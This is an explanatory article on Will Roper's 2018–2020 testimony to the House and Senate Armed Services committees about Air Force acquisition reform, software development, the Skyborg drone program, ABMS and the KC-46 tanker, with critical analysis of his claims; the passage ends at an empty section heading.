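# Will Roper's Testimony to Congress on Air Force Acquisition, Software and Autonomy, 2018–2020

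## Roper's post, the hearings and the acquisition rules at issue

Will Roper, an American physicist, ran weapons buying for the US Air Force from February 2018 to January 2021. He was Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, a civilian post that the president fills with the Senate's consent. The holder is also the Air Force's service acquisition executive, the official with overall responsibility for how the service develops and buys its equipment. The Army and Navy each have one too. NDIA's *Dr. Will Roper*, a profile from a defense industry association, put his portfolio at more than 550 programs and over $60 billion a year. While in office, he repeatedly testified to the Armed Services committees of Congress, arguing for faster buying, different treatment of software, and money for artificial intelligence, autonomous aircraft and a new battle network.

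Roper earned two physics degrees at Georgia Tech and a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford, according to the biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). From 2006 he advised on missile defense at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the Pentagon, and from 2010 to 2012 he was acting chief architect of the Missile Defense Agency. In August 2012 he became founding director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which Military Times called semi-secretive (*SCO head Roper nominated for Air Force job*, 2018). The office gave the services' existing weapons new uses by combining them or adding commercial technology. Roper listed swarming drones, hypervelocity guns and "arsenal planes" among its projects.

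The Strategic Capabilities Office built prototypes, and if one worked, a service took it over and paid for production and upkeep. So Roper's successes there were mostly in the early part of a weapon's life. Much of what he later proposed for the Air Force was that office's method on a far larger scale.

President Trump announced Roper's nomination on 3 January 2018, to fill the post William LaPlante had left. The Congressional Record (2018) shows the Senate taking up Roper's name with seven others on 15 February, and the Washington Examiner's *Senate picks up the pace with confirmations of Pentagon chief manager* reported his approval by voice vote that day. Online biographies disagree about when he took office. Some give 1 February, which is before the vote. Others give 9 March, but he testified as assistant secretary on 7 March and mentioned his "first 2 weeks in this job". He must therefore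 have started in the second half of February, which agrees with the career dates in the U.S. Air Force's *Dr. Will Roper*. He left when the administration changed, and Andrew Hunter eventually replaced him.

### The rules Congress had just changed

Roper inherited a buying system that Congress had spent three years rewriting, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that the Armed Services committees write each year. The Senate committee described the changes in the fiscal 2017 and 2018 acts as the most sweeping since 1986. At the House Armed Services Committee's hearing on 7 March 2018, published as *Assessing Military Service Acquisition Reform* (2019), the chairman, Texas Republican Mac Thornberry, spoke of hundreds of changes to the law. He wanted more value for taxpayers and a system quick enough for the threats the country faced. Adam Smith,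 the senior Democrat, was concerned about programs that tried to do everything at once. His chief example was the F-35 fighter, which he called "too big to fail" because the military had no other new fighter to buy.

In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for William Roper*, which he answered in writing before his nomination hearing, the senators also complained about software. They described the Pentagon spending billions of dollars and five to ten years on an information system and getting nothing usable. One example was an upgrade to the Air Force's air operations centers, the command posts that plan and direct air campaigns. Its development costs had doubled, and it was running three years late.

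Three of the new or expanded powers come up again and again in Roper's testimony.

**Milestone decision authority** is the power to approve a program's move from one phase to the next, such as from engineering development into production. An under secretary of defense had usually held it for the largest programs, so a service had to seek approval through the Pentagon's central staff. Congress returned the authority to the services for most major programs. A service acquisition executive can make these decisions or delegate them to the officers who run groups of programs. Congress also split the under secretary's job into two, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment.

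The transfer was incomplete. Bruce Jette, Roper's Army counterpart, told the House committee that section 807 of the NDAA still sent matters back up to the deputy secretary of defense, which added steps to a process Congress had meant to shorten.

Section 804 of the fiscal 2016 act, also called the middle tier of acquisition, created two quick routes around the normal process. Under rapid prototyping, a program has about five years to produce a working prototype that troops can keep using. Under rapid fielding, it starts production of a proven design within six months and finishes delivery within five years. Both routes skip much of the usual paperwork, including the Pentagon's joint process for approving military requirements. Jette objected that five years is too short to equip a force as large as the Army. He wanted the deadline to apply to the first usable units, not the full set.

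**Other transaction authority** lets the Pentagon sign agreements for research and prototypes outside the standard procurement contract rules. The authority matters most to companies that do little government work and have no staff to handle those rules. Congress had widened it, and the senators thought the Pentagon was reluctant to use it.

All three save time by removing reviews, or by moving them closer to the people running the program. But reviews sometimes catch bad estimates and immature designs, and Congress still cared who would catch them. Thornberry said that the committee had to monitor the services closely because it had given them more authority. A year later, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Air Force Modernization* (2019), Senator Angus King of Maine observed that the Air Force had been "particularly aggressive" in using the accelerated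 routes, including for its major programs. Lt. Gen. Arnold Bunch, Roper's military deputy, addressed the concern about oversight in his opening remarks, saying that the service reported to Congress on these programs three times a year.

### How the money and the hearings work

Each winter or spring the president sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The Armed Services committees, known as the authorizers, set policy and recommend funding levels in the NDAA. The Appropriations committees provide the money in a separate bill, and may set a higher or lower figure than the authorizers or attach different conditions. Roper testified to the authorizers, so the members he persuaded could change the law or recommend funding, but could not provide the money through the NDAA. When Senate appropriators took up the Air Force's $156.3 billion request for fiscal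 2019, the witnesses were Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson and the chief of staff, Gen. David Goldfein.

Congress also divides the money by purpose. Research and development funds normally stay available for two years, procurement funds for three, and operations and maintenance funds for one, and a program may not freely spend one kind of fund on another's purposes. This division suits aircraft, which are designed, built and then maintained, but it suits software badly because programmers keep developing a product after people start using it. Within research and development, the science and technology budget pays for basic research, applied research and early technology development. Rep. James Langevin of Rhode Island said at a March 2019 hearing that the fiscal 2020 request included $14.5 billion for science and technology, or 2.7 percent of the Pentagon's base budget.

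Two other features of the budget explain a complaint in nearly every Air Force statement of the period. The first is the continuing resolution, a stopgap Congress passes when it misses the October deadline, which broadly holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks most new programs. The second is the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped defense spending through fiscal 2021 and enforced the caps with automatic cuts. Congress raised the caps through a series of two-year deals, but the February 2018 deal covered only fiscal 2018 and 2019. Until Congress passed the next deal in August 2019, the Air Force faced a return to the lower limits in fiscal 2020.

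Before a hearing on the request, the witness files a prepared statement, which enters the record whether or not anyone reads it aloud. At the hearing he gives opening remarks of a few minutes. The chair and the senior member of the other party ask the first questions, and the other members follow. In the House, each member usually has five minutes, including the answers. On 7 March 2018 Rep. Joe Wilson of South Carolina spent part of his time introducing a question about Chinese access to American research, which he put to all three acquisition chiefs. When Roper's turn came, he noted that they were already over the limit and promised to be brief. Members can also send questions afterwards for written answers, and seven did so after that session. Some subjects never reach the public transcript. The March 2019 science hearing, for example, continued in closed session with classified material.

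*Assessing Military Acquisition Reform* (2018), the prepared statement for Roper's first House hearing, is in his name alone. Roper, Holmes and Nahom (2019, 2020) submitted joint statements, both titled *Department of the Air Force Acquisition and Modernization Programs*. Gen. James Holmes commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft, and David Nahom worked on its plans and programs. The joint statements are good evidence of the Air Force's official position but weaker evidence of Roper's own views, for which his spoken answers and nomination papers are better sources.

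### What he promised the Senate

At his nomination hearing on 18 January 2018, Roper told the senators in *Opening Statement* that adversaries had studied and copied decades-old American weapons, that mergers had left fewer defense companies, and that China was moving faster on technologies such as hypersonic weapons. He proposed trusting people over process. He would push decisions down to the lowest appropriate level, build and test more prototypes, and use more commercial technology. The prototypes were meant to let bad ideas fail early, before they became "programs of record", which have an established place in the budget and are hard to cancel.

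His 31 pages of written answers to the policy questionnaire are more revealing, at least on software. Roper wrote that the Air Force should buy its business systems entirely from the commercial market, except in extraordinary circumstances. For combat systems, he wanted software built in layers, as on a smartphone, with many programs sharing a common foundation and small teams able to change the applications without knowing the whole system. He wanted developers to see what they deliver as a platform rather than a finished product, and compared it to Android and iOS, which people expect to keep changing. In programs with both hardware and software, he thought the software should increasingly shape the hardware.

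Roper said more about artificial intelligence than the questions required. He wrote that it "could be the most impactful" of all new capabilities and that he wanted the Air Force to be "the bellwether". He said this would require advanced networks, computing power, common software and large sets of well-kept data. He also called for "attritable" systems, cheap enough to risk in combat, that would learn and adapt alongside expensive crewed ones. He was already working with the Air Force's laboratories on a project called Avatar to team semi-autonomous drones with fighters.

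Much of the rest is cautious. He promised to review the management of the F-35, the new intercontinental missile and the replacement for the JSTARS surveillance aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the hearing that his biggest worry about the F-35 was the cost of sustaining it. When the senators asked how he would increase the use of other transactions while preventing abuse, he replied that the Air Force would follow congressional direction, which does not really answer either part of the question. He promised metrics for his priorities but named none. He did agree that over-optimistic cost estimates disrupt programs, and he favored several independent estimates from people who do not answer to the program office.

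Asked whether he would accept full responsibility for the successes and failures of major programs, Roper wrote "Yes." But elsewhere in the document he wrote that it was unreasonable to blame people for things outside their control, especially early in a program, when he wanted them to take risks. He proposed no changes to the reform laws "at this time", though he backed three requests that Secretary Wilson had made the month before, including one for more flexible software funding.

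Roper's endorsement of the reforms is weak evidence of what he believed, because a nominee has every reason to praise the laws of the committee that will vote on him. His views on software and AI are stronger evidence, because they were specific and went beyond agreeing with the senators. He also answered yes to six standard questions about appearing before Congress, supplying documents and answering letters.

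### When he testified

Roper appeared before the Armed Services committees at least eight times, counting the nomination hearing.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Fellow witnesses or co-signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2018 | Senate, full committee | Nomination | Other nominees |
| 7 March 2018 | House, full committee | Acquisition reform in the services | Bruce Jette (Army), James Geurts (Navy) |
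| 14 March 2019 | House, seapower and projection forces | Air Force projection forces, fiscal 2020 | Lt. Gen. Timothy Fay |
| 28 March 2019 | House, intelligence and emerging threats | Science and technology, fiscal 2020 | Michael Griffin (Office of the Secretary of Defense), Jette, Geurts |
| 2 May 2019 | House, tactical air and land forces | Air Force acquisition and modernization, fiscal 2020 | Gen. James Holmes, Maj. Gen. David Nahom |
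| 27 February 2020 | House, seapower and projection forces | Air Force projection forces, fiscal 2021 | – |
| 10 March 2020 | House, tactical air and land forces | Tactical and rotary aircraft, fiscal 2021 | Holmes, Nahom (by then a lieutenant general) |
| 11 March 2020 | House, intelligence and emerging threats | Science and technology, fiscal 2021 | – |

Roper probably testified at a ninth hearing, since the House seapower subcommittee has a witness biography of him for a meeting on 14 March 2018. In the transcript of the 28 March 2019 hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology* (2020), Langevin said that the Pentagon's most senior science and technology leaders were testifying on the subject for the first time in many Congresses.

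Most of the hearings on the list were held in the House. Bunch spoke for the acquisition office when the Senate's Airland subcommittee, which oversees most Air Force aircraft programs, held hearings on modernization in April 2018 and April 2019. He also did so in April 2018 at the House Armed Services Committee's hearing *Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request for Combat Aviation Programs* (2018). Roper did not testify at the Senate's March 2019 hearing on military space programs either; the Air Force sent the general in charge of its space acquisition center. The fullest account of Roper's views in the Senate hearings therefore dates from January 2018, before he had run any Air Force programs.

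## What his prepared statements argued

Roper's first statement to Congress as acquisition chief was mostly about who should make decisions. He wrote it for the House hearing of 7 March 2018, about two weeks into the job. He said his top priority was to give the workforce "power at the edge", meaning that the people running a program would make its main decisions. He largely repeated what he had told the Senate in January about prototypes and commercial technology. Near the end, he wrote that the Air Force could have artificial intelligence if it learned to buy and update software as commercial companies do.

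By 2020 Roper could cite programs and numbers, as well as ABMS, a battle network that he called a test of how fast the whole system could move. Many passages from that year appear in more than one document. Roper and Nahom (2020), in *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization*, argued for faster buying in a passage that Roper and colleagues filed again almost word for word twelve days later. The next day Roper alone signed *Fiscal Year 2021 Air Force Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2020), which has the same description of Skyborg as the generals' joint statement. His sole signature ties him personally to that description. Because these documents share text from one office, a claim that appears in two or three of them is still a single claim.

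### Years removed from schedules

In March 2018 the Air Force held milestone decision authority over 41 of its 54 largest programs (76 percent), up from 19 of 49 (39 percent) before the fiscal 2016 NDAA. Program executive officers, who each oversee a group of related programs, made the decisions for all 43 mid-sized programs and had delegated decisions on 274 of the 376 smaller ones to their deputies or to program directors. Roper wrote that a new batch of GPS satellites, a nuclear reentry vehicle and a protected satellite communications program had each saved months of preparation for Pentagon review boards.

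Most of this must have happened before he arrived. The counts also show only who may approve a program's next step, not whether the approvals came sooner or were any good. He offered three examples on those questions, without dates.

On 14 March 2019, Roper said the Air Force had removed 78½ years of unnecessary schedule from its programs (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of the Air Force Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request*, 2020). That May, the U.S. Air Force announced a total of 100.5 years in *Need for speed*. Both aircraft statements of early 2020 gave a total of 125 years, with 150 expected by the summer. In his spoken opening on 10 March 2020, Roper gave the figure as "approximately 125 years" and credited section 804 and prototyping (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Tactical and Rotary Aircraft Acquisition and Modernization Programs*, 2021).

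The count began with a memo of May 2018, in which Roper told the program executive officers to track how much faster each program would go than under a traditional approach. In effect, each office subtracted its new schedule from the one it would otherwise have followed, and the Air Force added up the differences. Defense News' *Air Force meets its goal to shave a century* (2019) explained where the time came from. New programs could write their plans under section 804, which took five years off each of two hypersonic missiles. Older programs reviewed their schedules and removed tasks that did not apply. Some offices borrowed commercial methods, and a classified space program brought the total past 100 years by saving six months with agile software development.

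All of these were savings on paper. An invented example with three programs shows how far they can be from savings in fact:

| Invented program | Traditional plan | New plan | Years "removed" | What then happens | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 6 years | 4 | Delivers after 8 years | 2 |
| B | 9 years | 5 years | 4 | Air Force cancels it | 0 |
| C | 7 years | 5 years | 2 | Delivers after 7 years | 0 |
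| Total | | | 10 | | 2 |

The service can announce that it has removed ten years from its schedules when it approves the new plans, but it ends up saving two. Even if every plan had held, no one would have received a weapon ten years early, because the programs run side by side and the largest single gain is four years. The traditional plan is also only an estimate, since no one went on to follow it. If each office had assumed one more year for that plan, the announced total would have risen to 13 years with no change in the work.

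Something like program B happened to one of the two hypersonic missiles. In his written statement, printed with the House Armed Services Committee's March 2019 science hearing, Roper claimed to have cut a total of ten years from the two missiles' schedules and expected an early operational capability in 2021. A year later, he put the acceleration at four to five years each and promised an operational capability by the end of fiscal 2022. By then the Air Force had chosen one missile, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon, and was finishing the other's design only to keep a record of it. Roper presented the early choice as a benefit of section 804, since the service had made it a year ahead of plan. That is a fair point, because a service builds prototypes largely so that it can drop the weaker option early. But the Air Force cannot speed up delivery of a missile it will not field, and Roper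 did not say whether the 125 years still included those he had claimed for the dropped missile.

Roper did not expect to keep all the time savings. He told Defense News that some programs would slip and that he would compare the service's expected savings with its actual savings. That comparison would have been more useful to Congress than the larger planned total, but his 2020 statements include only the planned total.

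Acquisition Talk's *Thorny questions about Air Force's pronounced 100 years of savings* (2019), a post on a defense-buying blog, raised the problem of checking the total time saved. A schedule can be measured from contract award to first flight, the production decision or first use by troops, and a program may gain time on one measure while losing it on another. Most of the officials who approved the estimates would have moved on before anyone could test them. The post also warned that contractors rewarded for a short schedule may meet the date without delivering the capability. It proposed sending one hypersonic project through the normal process as a control, which would have meant deliberately slowing a weapon the service wanted quickly. A less disruptive suggestion was to move the official target dates of existing programs forward, so that anyone could later see which ones met them.

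In the two aircraft statements of 2020, the co-signers wrote that rapid prototyping was "trimming non-value-added steps", and also that the 55 programs on the middle-tier route kept the same documentation and discipline as traditional ones. Both claims can be true if programs had been losing time mostly to waiting for meetings and signatures, roughly as Roper had described in 2018. But the co-signers did not list the steps that were cut, and auditors later looked at what the programs had in place.

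They also applied the argument for speed to aircraft design. Under a plan called the Digital Century Series, the Air Force would buy small batches of aircraft that it could keep upgrading, instead of one new fighter each generation. Before building anything, it would use detailed computer models to find problems in design, assembly and maintenance. The plan did not last long in its original form. In June 2022 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the crewed fighter at the center of the effort was too complex to produce a new version about every five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaders in Action*.

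### Software

Software was the first item on the 2018 statement's list of things to improve. Nine of the Air Force's major programs had exceeded their original cost baselines, and Roper classed five of them as software-driven:

- the GPS Next-Generation Operational Control System, which runs the GPS satellites from the ground;
- the Joint Space Operations Center Mission System, Increment 2, for monitoring objects in orbit;
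- the Defense Enterprise Accounting and Management System;
- the Air Operations Center Weapon System, Increment 10.2, the late command-post upgrade that senators had complained about;
- the Mission Planning System, Increment 5.

He concluded from this that the Air Force should train and equip its staff to manage software differently from hardware. The list is good evidence that software was causing trouble, but weaker evidence that software programs overran more often than others, because he did not say how many of the programs that stayed within their baselines were also software-driven. He also did not say how large the overruns were. His explanation for the trouble was more persuasive than the count. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told reporters that the old buying system was made for aircraft and submarines, and that software is no longer relevant by the time the service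 takes ownership of it.

His example of a better way was the Air Operations Center Pathfinder. The program office for the command posts had partnered with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which the Pentagon had set up to work with technology companies, and the Air Force Digital Service, a team of software specialists. They delivered applications one after another on a modern software foundation, so users did not have to wait for a complete upgrade. Roper wrote that a new application took an average of 120 days from development to delivery. His main lesson was to adopt the modern architecture at the start, because it lets a team keep adding to the product.

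The comparison with Increment 10.2 is striking but uneven, because building one application is a much smaller job than upgrading the whole system. Roper also wrote that one application "slashes the time to develop by 85 percent, while halving error rates". He didn't name the application or give the original time. The sentence could even mean that the application helped its users develop a product of their own, such as a plan, in 85 percent less time. Either would be a real gain, but a reader in Congress could not have checked it without those details.

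By 2020 the experiment had become general policy. Roper and colleagues reported that the Air Force had a chief software officer, a program executive office for digital work and more than 60 agile coding teams, some inside aircraft programs such as the F-16 and B-21 and others in separate "software factories". They wrote that cycle times had fallen to weeks or even days. The teams used DevSecOps, in which automated tests and security checks run with each small release. A new program could use a shared cloud and two shared coding platforms that already had security approval, instead of building and clearing its own. Teams packed their code into containers, which bundle software with everything it needs to run, and the F-16 team gave the Pentagon's first demonstration of Kubernetes, a commercial tool for managing containers.

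The best figures came from Kessel Run, the software factory that grew out of Pathfinder. It had delivered 26 capabilities to more than 10,000 users in the air operations centers, with updates every 11 hours on average. If that means one update every 11 hours across all 26, each capability changed about once every 12 days (26 × 11 = 286 hours), which is still very fast for military software. The 120-day figure from 2018 was the time to produce a new application, so it is not comparable with these update intervals. Frequent updates also do not show that costs fell or that air campaigns ran better. Of the five programs over their cost baselines in 2018, the air operations centers are the only one whose progress Roper mentioned again in his 2020 statements.

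### From "skyborg" to Skyborg

Roper described a kind of "skyborg" in March 2018, before the word referred to an aircraft program. He began by observing that if the country went to war, its people would learn from the first day of fighting but its equipment would not. He asked the committee to imagine drones, planes, satellites and cyber tools that each learned from what they sensed, shared the data and then learned together "at machine speed". He wrote that this was not science fiction and that the Air Force could build it at once if it cared as much about data, software and networks as about aircraft. He gave no test results or cost for that claim, so it is best read as an argument about priorities.

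The statement discussed cheap drones separately, under commercial technology. The Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology project used methods such as 3-D printing to design uncrewed aircraft with a limited life. Besides being cheap, an attritable aircraft had to be good enough to reuse and "dangerous enough to kill the enemy if ignored". The last condition matters economically because an enemy who cannot safely ignore a cheap drone has to spend a missile on it, perhaps one that costs more than the drone. Roper did not connect these aircraft with Skyborg in 2018.

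On 5 March 2019 the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone from the attritable project, flew for 72 minutes in Arizona. In his statement for that month's science hearing, printed by the House Armed Services Committee, Roper called the flight the first step of Skyborg. He had earlier used that name for a whole force that learns together, but he now defined it more narrowly as research on "aircraft piloted by artificial intelligence". He said the next step was to treat the aircraft as a software platform that could become an "artificially intelligent wingman", flying beside a pilot and taking on more dangerous jobs than a crewed fighter.

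In 2020 Roper described Skyborg as combining AI with autonomous aircraft so that crewed and uncrewed aircraft could work as a team. The software would range from simple algorithms to "fully autonomous flight controls", and the Air Force would develop it with its AI Accelerator at MIT. If Skyborg worked, it would enter service through the next fighter program or as a new program of record.

Skyborg was one of the first three Vanguards, projects meant to carry technology from the Air Force Research Laboratory into programs that buy equipment. Laboratory work often stalls at that point because no program has planned or budgeted to take it over. Roper modeled the process on his old Strategic Capabilities Office, and it ran roughly as follows:

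1. Operators, force planners, technologists and program managers check that an idea is feasible, useful in combat and worth the money.
2. A council led by the under secretary and the vice chief of staff approves it, which commits the whole service.
3. A program executive officer takes responsibility at the start and plans how the Air Force would buy the result, while science funds pay for the remaining research.
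4. If the prototypes and experiments succeed, the technology moves into an operational program.

The third step is the real change because it involves a future buyer before the research ends. The other two Vanguards were Golden Horde, in which weapons share data and coordinate their attacks, and Navigation Technology Satellite 3, which would test ways to make satellite navigation harder to disrupt. In March 2019 Roper had projected that the satellite would launch in 2022. A year later the projected date had slipped to 2023, even though the satellite had become a Vanguard.

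### ABMS as a military "internet of things"

The networked part of the 2018 skyborg idea reappeared in ABMS, which Roper had not mentioned in that first statement. By 2020 the secretary of defense had put the Air Force in charge of developing the concept for JADC2, and Roper and Nahom wrote that ABMS would power it. They called it a militarized "internet of things", after the networks that let household devices exchange data. Any sensor in any service would pass what it detected to any weapon in range, and AI and data analysis would help forces "to fight at machine speeds".

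They thought a network like this was too complex to design in full and then build, because early mistakes would compound, so they borrowed from DevSecOps. The Air Force would develop thin "slices" of hardware and software (cloud storage, data management, radios that software can reconfigure), test them together in a live exercise every four months, and use the results to plan the next round. The 2020 budget request included 28 such development projects.

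The first exercise, in December 2019, linked Air Force aircraft, Navy ships and aircraft, Army air defense and artillery units, space sensors and a special operations team against a simulated cruise missile. It met 26 of its 28 connectivity objectives. One of them was the first link between an F-22 and an F-35, through a translating device called gatewayONE. Roper wrote that in the same month an AC-130 gunship used SpaceX's Starlink satellites to send target coordinates to Army forces.

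These results are good evidence that equipment from different services could exchange data, which had long been difficult. They do not show that commanders made better or faster decisions with the data, and an exercise against a simulated missile is weak evidence of how the network would perform under jamming or cyberattack. Roper and Nahom wrote that the failures mattered more than the successes, because "failing and fixing fast is the core acquisition principle". But they did not tell the committee which two objectives had failed. They also gave no total cost or completion date for ABMS, and auditors soon raised both omissions.

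### Human control, testing and safety

Roper wrote very little about who would control these systems. In 2018 he wanted AI mainly to shorten the cycle in which a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts. He wrote that AI would pull that cycle into "a knot of unprecedented decision speed". He did not say which of the four steps a person would still perform, though deciding and acting can include choosing a target and firing on it.

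In 2019 Roper reported that a remote pilot controlled the Valkyrie on its first flight while the aircraft managed its own stability. He was describing one test and did not set a rule for later ones. In his opening remarks at the March 2019 science hearing, Langevin asked the Pentagon to develop policy for using AI "effectively and ethically". Roper's written statement for the hearing did not address the subject.

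Roper's language in 2020 is no more exact. "Fully autonomous flight controls" refers to flying and does not necessarily include firing weapons. He called Golden Horde's weapons "semi-autonomous" but did not explain what a human operator would still do, or whether a person would approve each target. He used the word "trust" once, about an application in which intelligence analysts label video to train algorithms. The tests he reported or planned for the drones covered speed, altitude, payload, radio links, reliability, upkeep and cost. He described no test of whether the AI chose the right action, or of what it would do if it lost contact with its pilot.

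The Pentagon had had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and it adopted ethical principles for AI two weeks before the March 2020 hearings. Budget statements are mainly requests for money, and the Air Force kept some details for classified sessions. The statements' silence on control and safety is therefore poor evidence that engineers were ignoring either. It does show that Roper did not think he needed to address them in public to win the committees' support.

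Safety was prominent in the joint statement of 10 March 2020, but it meant the safety of aircrews. Roper and his colleagues discussed accident rates, ejection seats and faulty oxygen supplies at some length. The automated system with the clearest safety record in any of these statements was a modest one on the F-16, which had already saved nine lives by taking over and pulling the aircraft up when it was about to hit the ground.

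## How he answered lawmakers' questions

At the House Armed Services Committee's hearing on 7 March 2018, Thornberry asked the three acquisition chiefs whether Congress had got anything wrong in its reforms. Jette named two provisions he wanted changed. Roper told the committee to "declare victory on the reforms". He agreed that section 807 caused some trouble, but called this an implementation detail and expected to come back only with "slight friction points". He answered directly, but he was two weeks into the job and had hardly used the new powers. Later in the same hearing he was much less sure that the powers would work for software.

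### Measuring the results

Thornberry also wanted to know how to measure what the reforms produced, as opposed to how the process had changed. Roper said that programs already tracked cost in many ways and that he expected more demand for measures of time. He listed five:

- time to contract;
- time to complete development;
- time to field;
- time to fail, so that a bad program would not collapse ten years after it began;
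- time to upgrade, which he thought especially poor for software.

Time to field and time to upgrade come closest to what Thornberry wanted, because both end with troops using something new. Time to contract still measures the process. Time to fail is the most original of the five, because it would give an office credit for stopping early. But a program could do well on all five and still deliver equipment that works badly. Jette said he had once taken over two Army programs that counted as successes although "nothing worked", and Geurts wanted to know whether equipment was available, capable and plentiful enough.

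Roper's headline number two years later, the 125 years removed from schedules, is not one of these five measures.

### Prototypes and thinner oversight

Smith asked what the Pentagon should have done differently with the F-35 back in 1997. Roper answered with a rule from the Air Force's experimental aircraft of the Cold War, "only do one new thing per prototype." He said each aircraft should add one feature to what had been proved on the last one. If that feature does not work, engineers know what will drive the cost or the delay. His example was the A-12, which mastered flight at three times the speed of sound before the Air Force moved on to the two-seat SR-71.

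This answer addressed Smith's point better than most of Roper's others that day, and Smith called the idea "absolutely crucial". The discipline matters more than the prototype, since the F-35 also had a prototype, the X-35, which Geurts had worked on. But Smith thought Congress kept agreeing to do everything at once because officials kept briefing it on what Russia and China were building. Roper's rule does not reduce that pressure, and his own warnings about China probably added to it.

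Rep. Vicky Hartzler of Missouri noted that the Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office was running two large programs, the B-21 bomber and the X-37B spaceplane. She asked whether the Pentagon should scrap its normal process and buy everything through such offices. Roper replied that the office had no special legal powers and followed the same acquisition rules as everyone else. It had well-trained managers and much less oversight, with a board of directors instead of continual reviews. He wanted to move people between it and the ordinary program offices until "everyone is a rapid capabilities office".

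So his answer was that the law could stay as it was if the Air Force changed its habits. He did not address how this would work for the more than 550 programs in his portfolio. A board of senior officials can follow a few important programs closely but not that many, so most would get less oversight.

Rep. Jackie Speier of California asked about this in writing after the hearing. She wanted to know whether each service had compared its traditional programs with its faster ones, including how well each kind set requirements and made a business case before large purchases. The committee printed replies from Jette and Geurts, but only a note under Roper's name that the information was not available in time. The same note appears under five other members' questions to him. He may have replied later.

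At a hearing on 27 February 2020, Rep. Michael Conaway of Texas asked Roper whether new engines for the B-52 bomber were on schedule and on budget, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Air Force Projection Forces Aviation Programs and Capabilities* (2021). "Sir, it is going well," Roper said. He explained that rapid prototyping authority had let the program start much earlier, and that engine makers would first fit digital models of their engines to Boeing's model of the aircraft. He described the order of work clearly but gave no date or cost, though Conaway had asked about both.

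On 11 March 2020, Rep. Jim Cooper of Tennessee worried that the services were choosing weapons from a catalog instead of telling industry what they needed (House Armed Services Committee, *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, 2021). Roper replied that prototyping let the government do more of the design without committing itself to years of production. He said that if the money came late, the Air Force had to take whatever industry could already build, but if it came a little early, there was time to explore. This is a better argument for section 804 than the total of years saved, because it would hold even if the final weapon arrived no sooner.

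### Software as "a different beast"

In 2018 Rep. Susan Davis of California asked how to teach acquisition officers to think strategically and how much the services learned from one another. Roper said that program managers had needed to be experts in bureaucracy above all. He complained that almost every system the Air Force built had software, "but none of it is common, none of it is recycled", whereas commercial companies used the same code everywhere. He wanted to try some work across programs. He answered Davis only loosely, but he identified a drawback of organizing everything by aircraft or satellite.

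Rep. Elise Stefanik of New York then asked whether a limited buying authority for Cyber Command, worth up to $75 million a year, had made it quicker to get cyber tools. Roper did not discuss Cyber Command. He called software "a different beast" that probably needed its own process and differently trained people. He said it was "an open question" whether Congress had already given the services enough authority. Stefanik agreed and asked to hear more about what he needed. Roper had now told the committee where its reforms might fall short, which he had not done when Thornberry asked him directly.

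The hardest software question came from Rep. Robert Wittman of Virginia, who asked on 27 February 2020 whether the $1.9 billion the Air Force had spent upgrading the B-2 bomber's Defensive Management System had been a mistake. The system helps the crew detect and avoid air defenses, and the Air Force now wanted to scale back the upgrade. Wittman read Roper his own words from the year before, that the service could not take risks with the B-2's ability to penetrate defended airspace until the B-21 arrived.

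Nahom answered the military part of the question and offered a classified briefing on how to reduce the risk. Roper explained what had gone wrong with the software. He had hoped agile development would rescue the program, as it had the air operations centers. The switch delayed the program by six to eight months. Then code that worked in Northrop Grumman's development environment failed on the aircraft, because the developers did not know all the quirks of the B-2's old computers. They had to find and fix each problem and retest the connected systems. "The embedded systems are going to eat our lunch," Roper said of any similar upgrade in the future.

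This is the most informative thing he told Congress about software, because it describes his preferred method failing to save a program. It also shows why Kessel Run's success would be hard to repeat on older aircraft, because the command posts could run their applications on new computers. Roper thought containers would solve the problem, and said the Air Force had moved code from a laptop to an F-16 with no change in how it ran. But he overstated what containers do when he said they make code run identically on any kind of computer, because a container still needs a compatible processor and operating system. Neither witness said whether the $1.9 billion had been a mistake.

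### The KC-46 tanker

Members pressed Roper harder on the KC-46, Boeing's tanker, than on any of his new ideas that day. The operator who guides the plane's refueling boom had no window and used cameras and a display, called the remote vision system, but the picture was not good enough. Meanwhile, the Air Force proposed to buy 15 more KC-46s and retire 29 older tankers.

The subcommittee's chairman, Rep. Joe Courtney of Connecticut, asked how the Air Force had studied the fault. Roper said that 18 months earlier the two sides had still been "arguing over pictures", some washed out and some clear. They then brought in experts on human vision, and the Air Force added nine measurable performance requirements to the contract. He claimed they had made more progress in the last three weeks than in the year before.

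Wittman asked whether the repair would be two years late, as the Air Force chief of staff had told Congress, and whether it would be wise to slow or pause deliveries. Roper asked for a few more weeks on the question of the delay. On deliveries, he said the contract had called for three aircraft a month, but the service was accepting 2.2 on average and planned to go down to 1.25 by the end of 2020. That rate is 15 a year, the lowest number without a cost penalty. Below 12 a year, Roper said, the Air Force would break the contract and lose its negotiated prices.

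Rep. Donald Norcross of New Jersey, who had just seen the aircraft, accepted the logic because Boeing could replace a vision system much faster than it could build a missing tanker. Boeing would also pay for the replacement. Rep. Trent Kelly of Mississippi thought the bargain was absurd because the Air Force owed a penalty for taking too few tankers, but Boeing owed none for delivering tankers that did not meet the requirements. He offered this as a comment, so Roper did not have to respond.

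Roper had inherited the tanker contract, and his criticism of it was sound. The contract fixed the price of a tanker "that can tank" and left the design to Boeing, so the government could see little of the riskiest part. He called this a very bad way to buy something nobody had built before. He also admitted to Conaway that a second fault, a boom too stiff for the A-10 attack aircraft, came from a requirement the Air Force had changed. His answers explained why the service kept buying a flawed tanker. Nahom had to defend retiring the older tankers, and he conceded that this put current operations at risk.

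### Giving up aircraft before their replacements were ready

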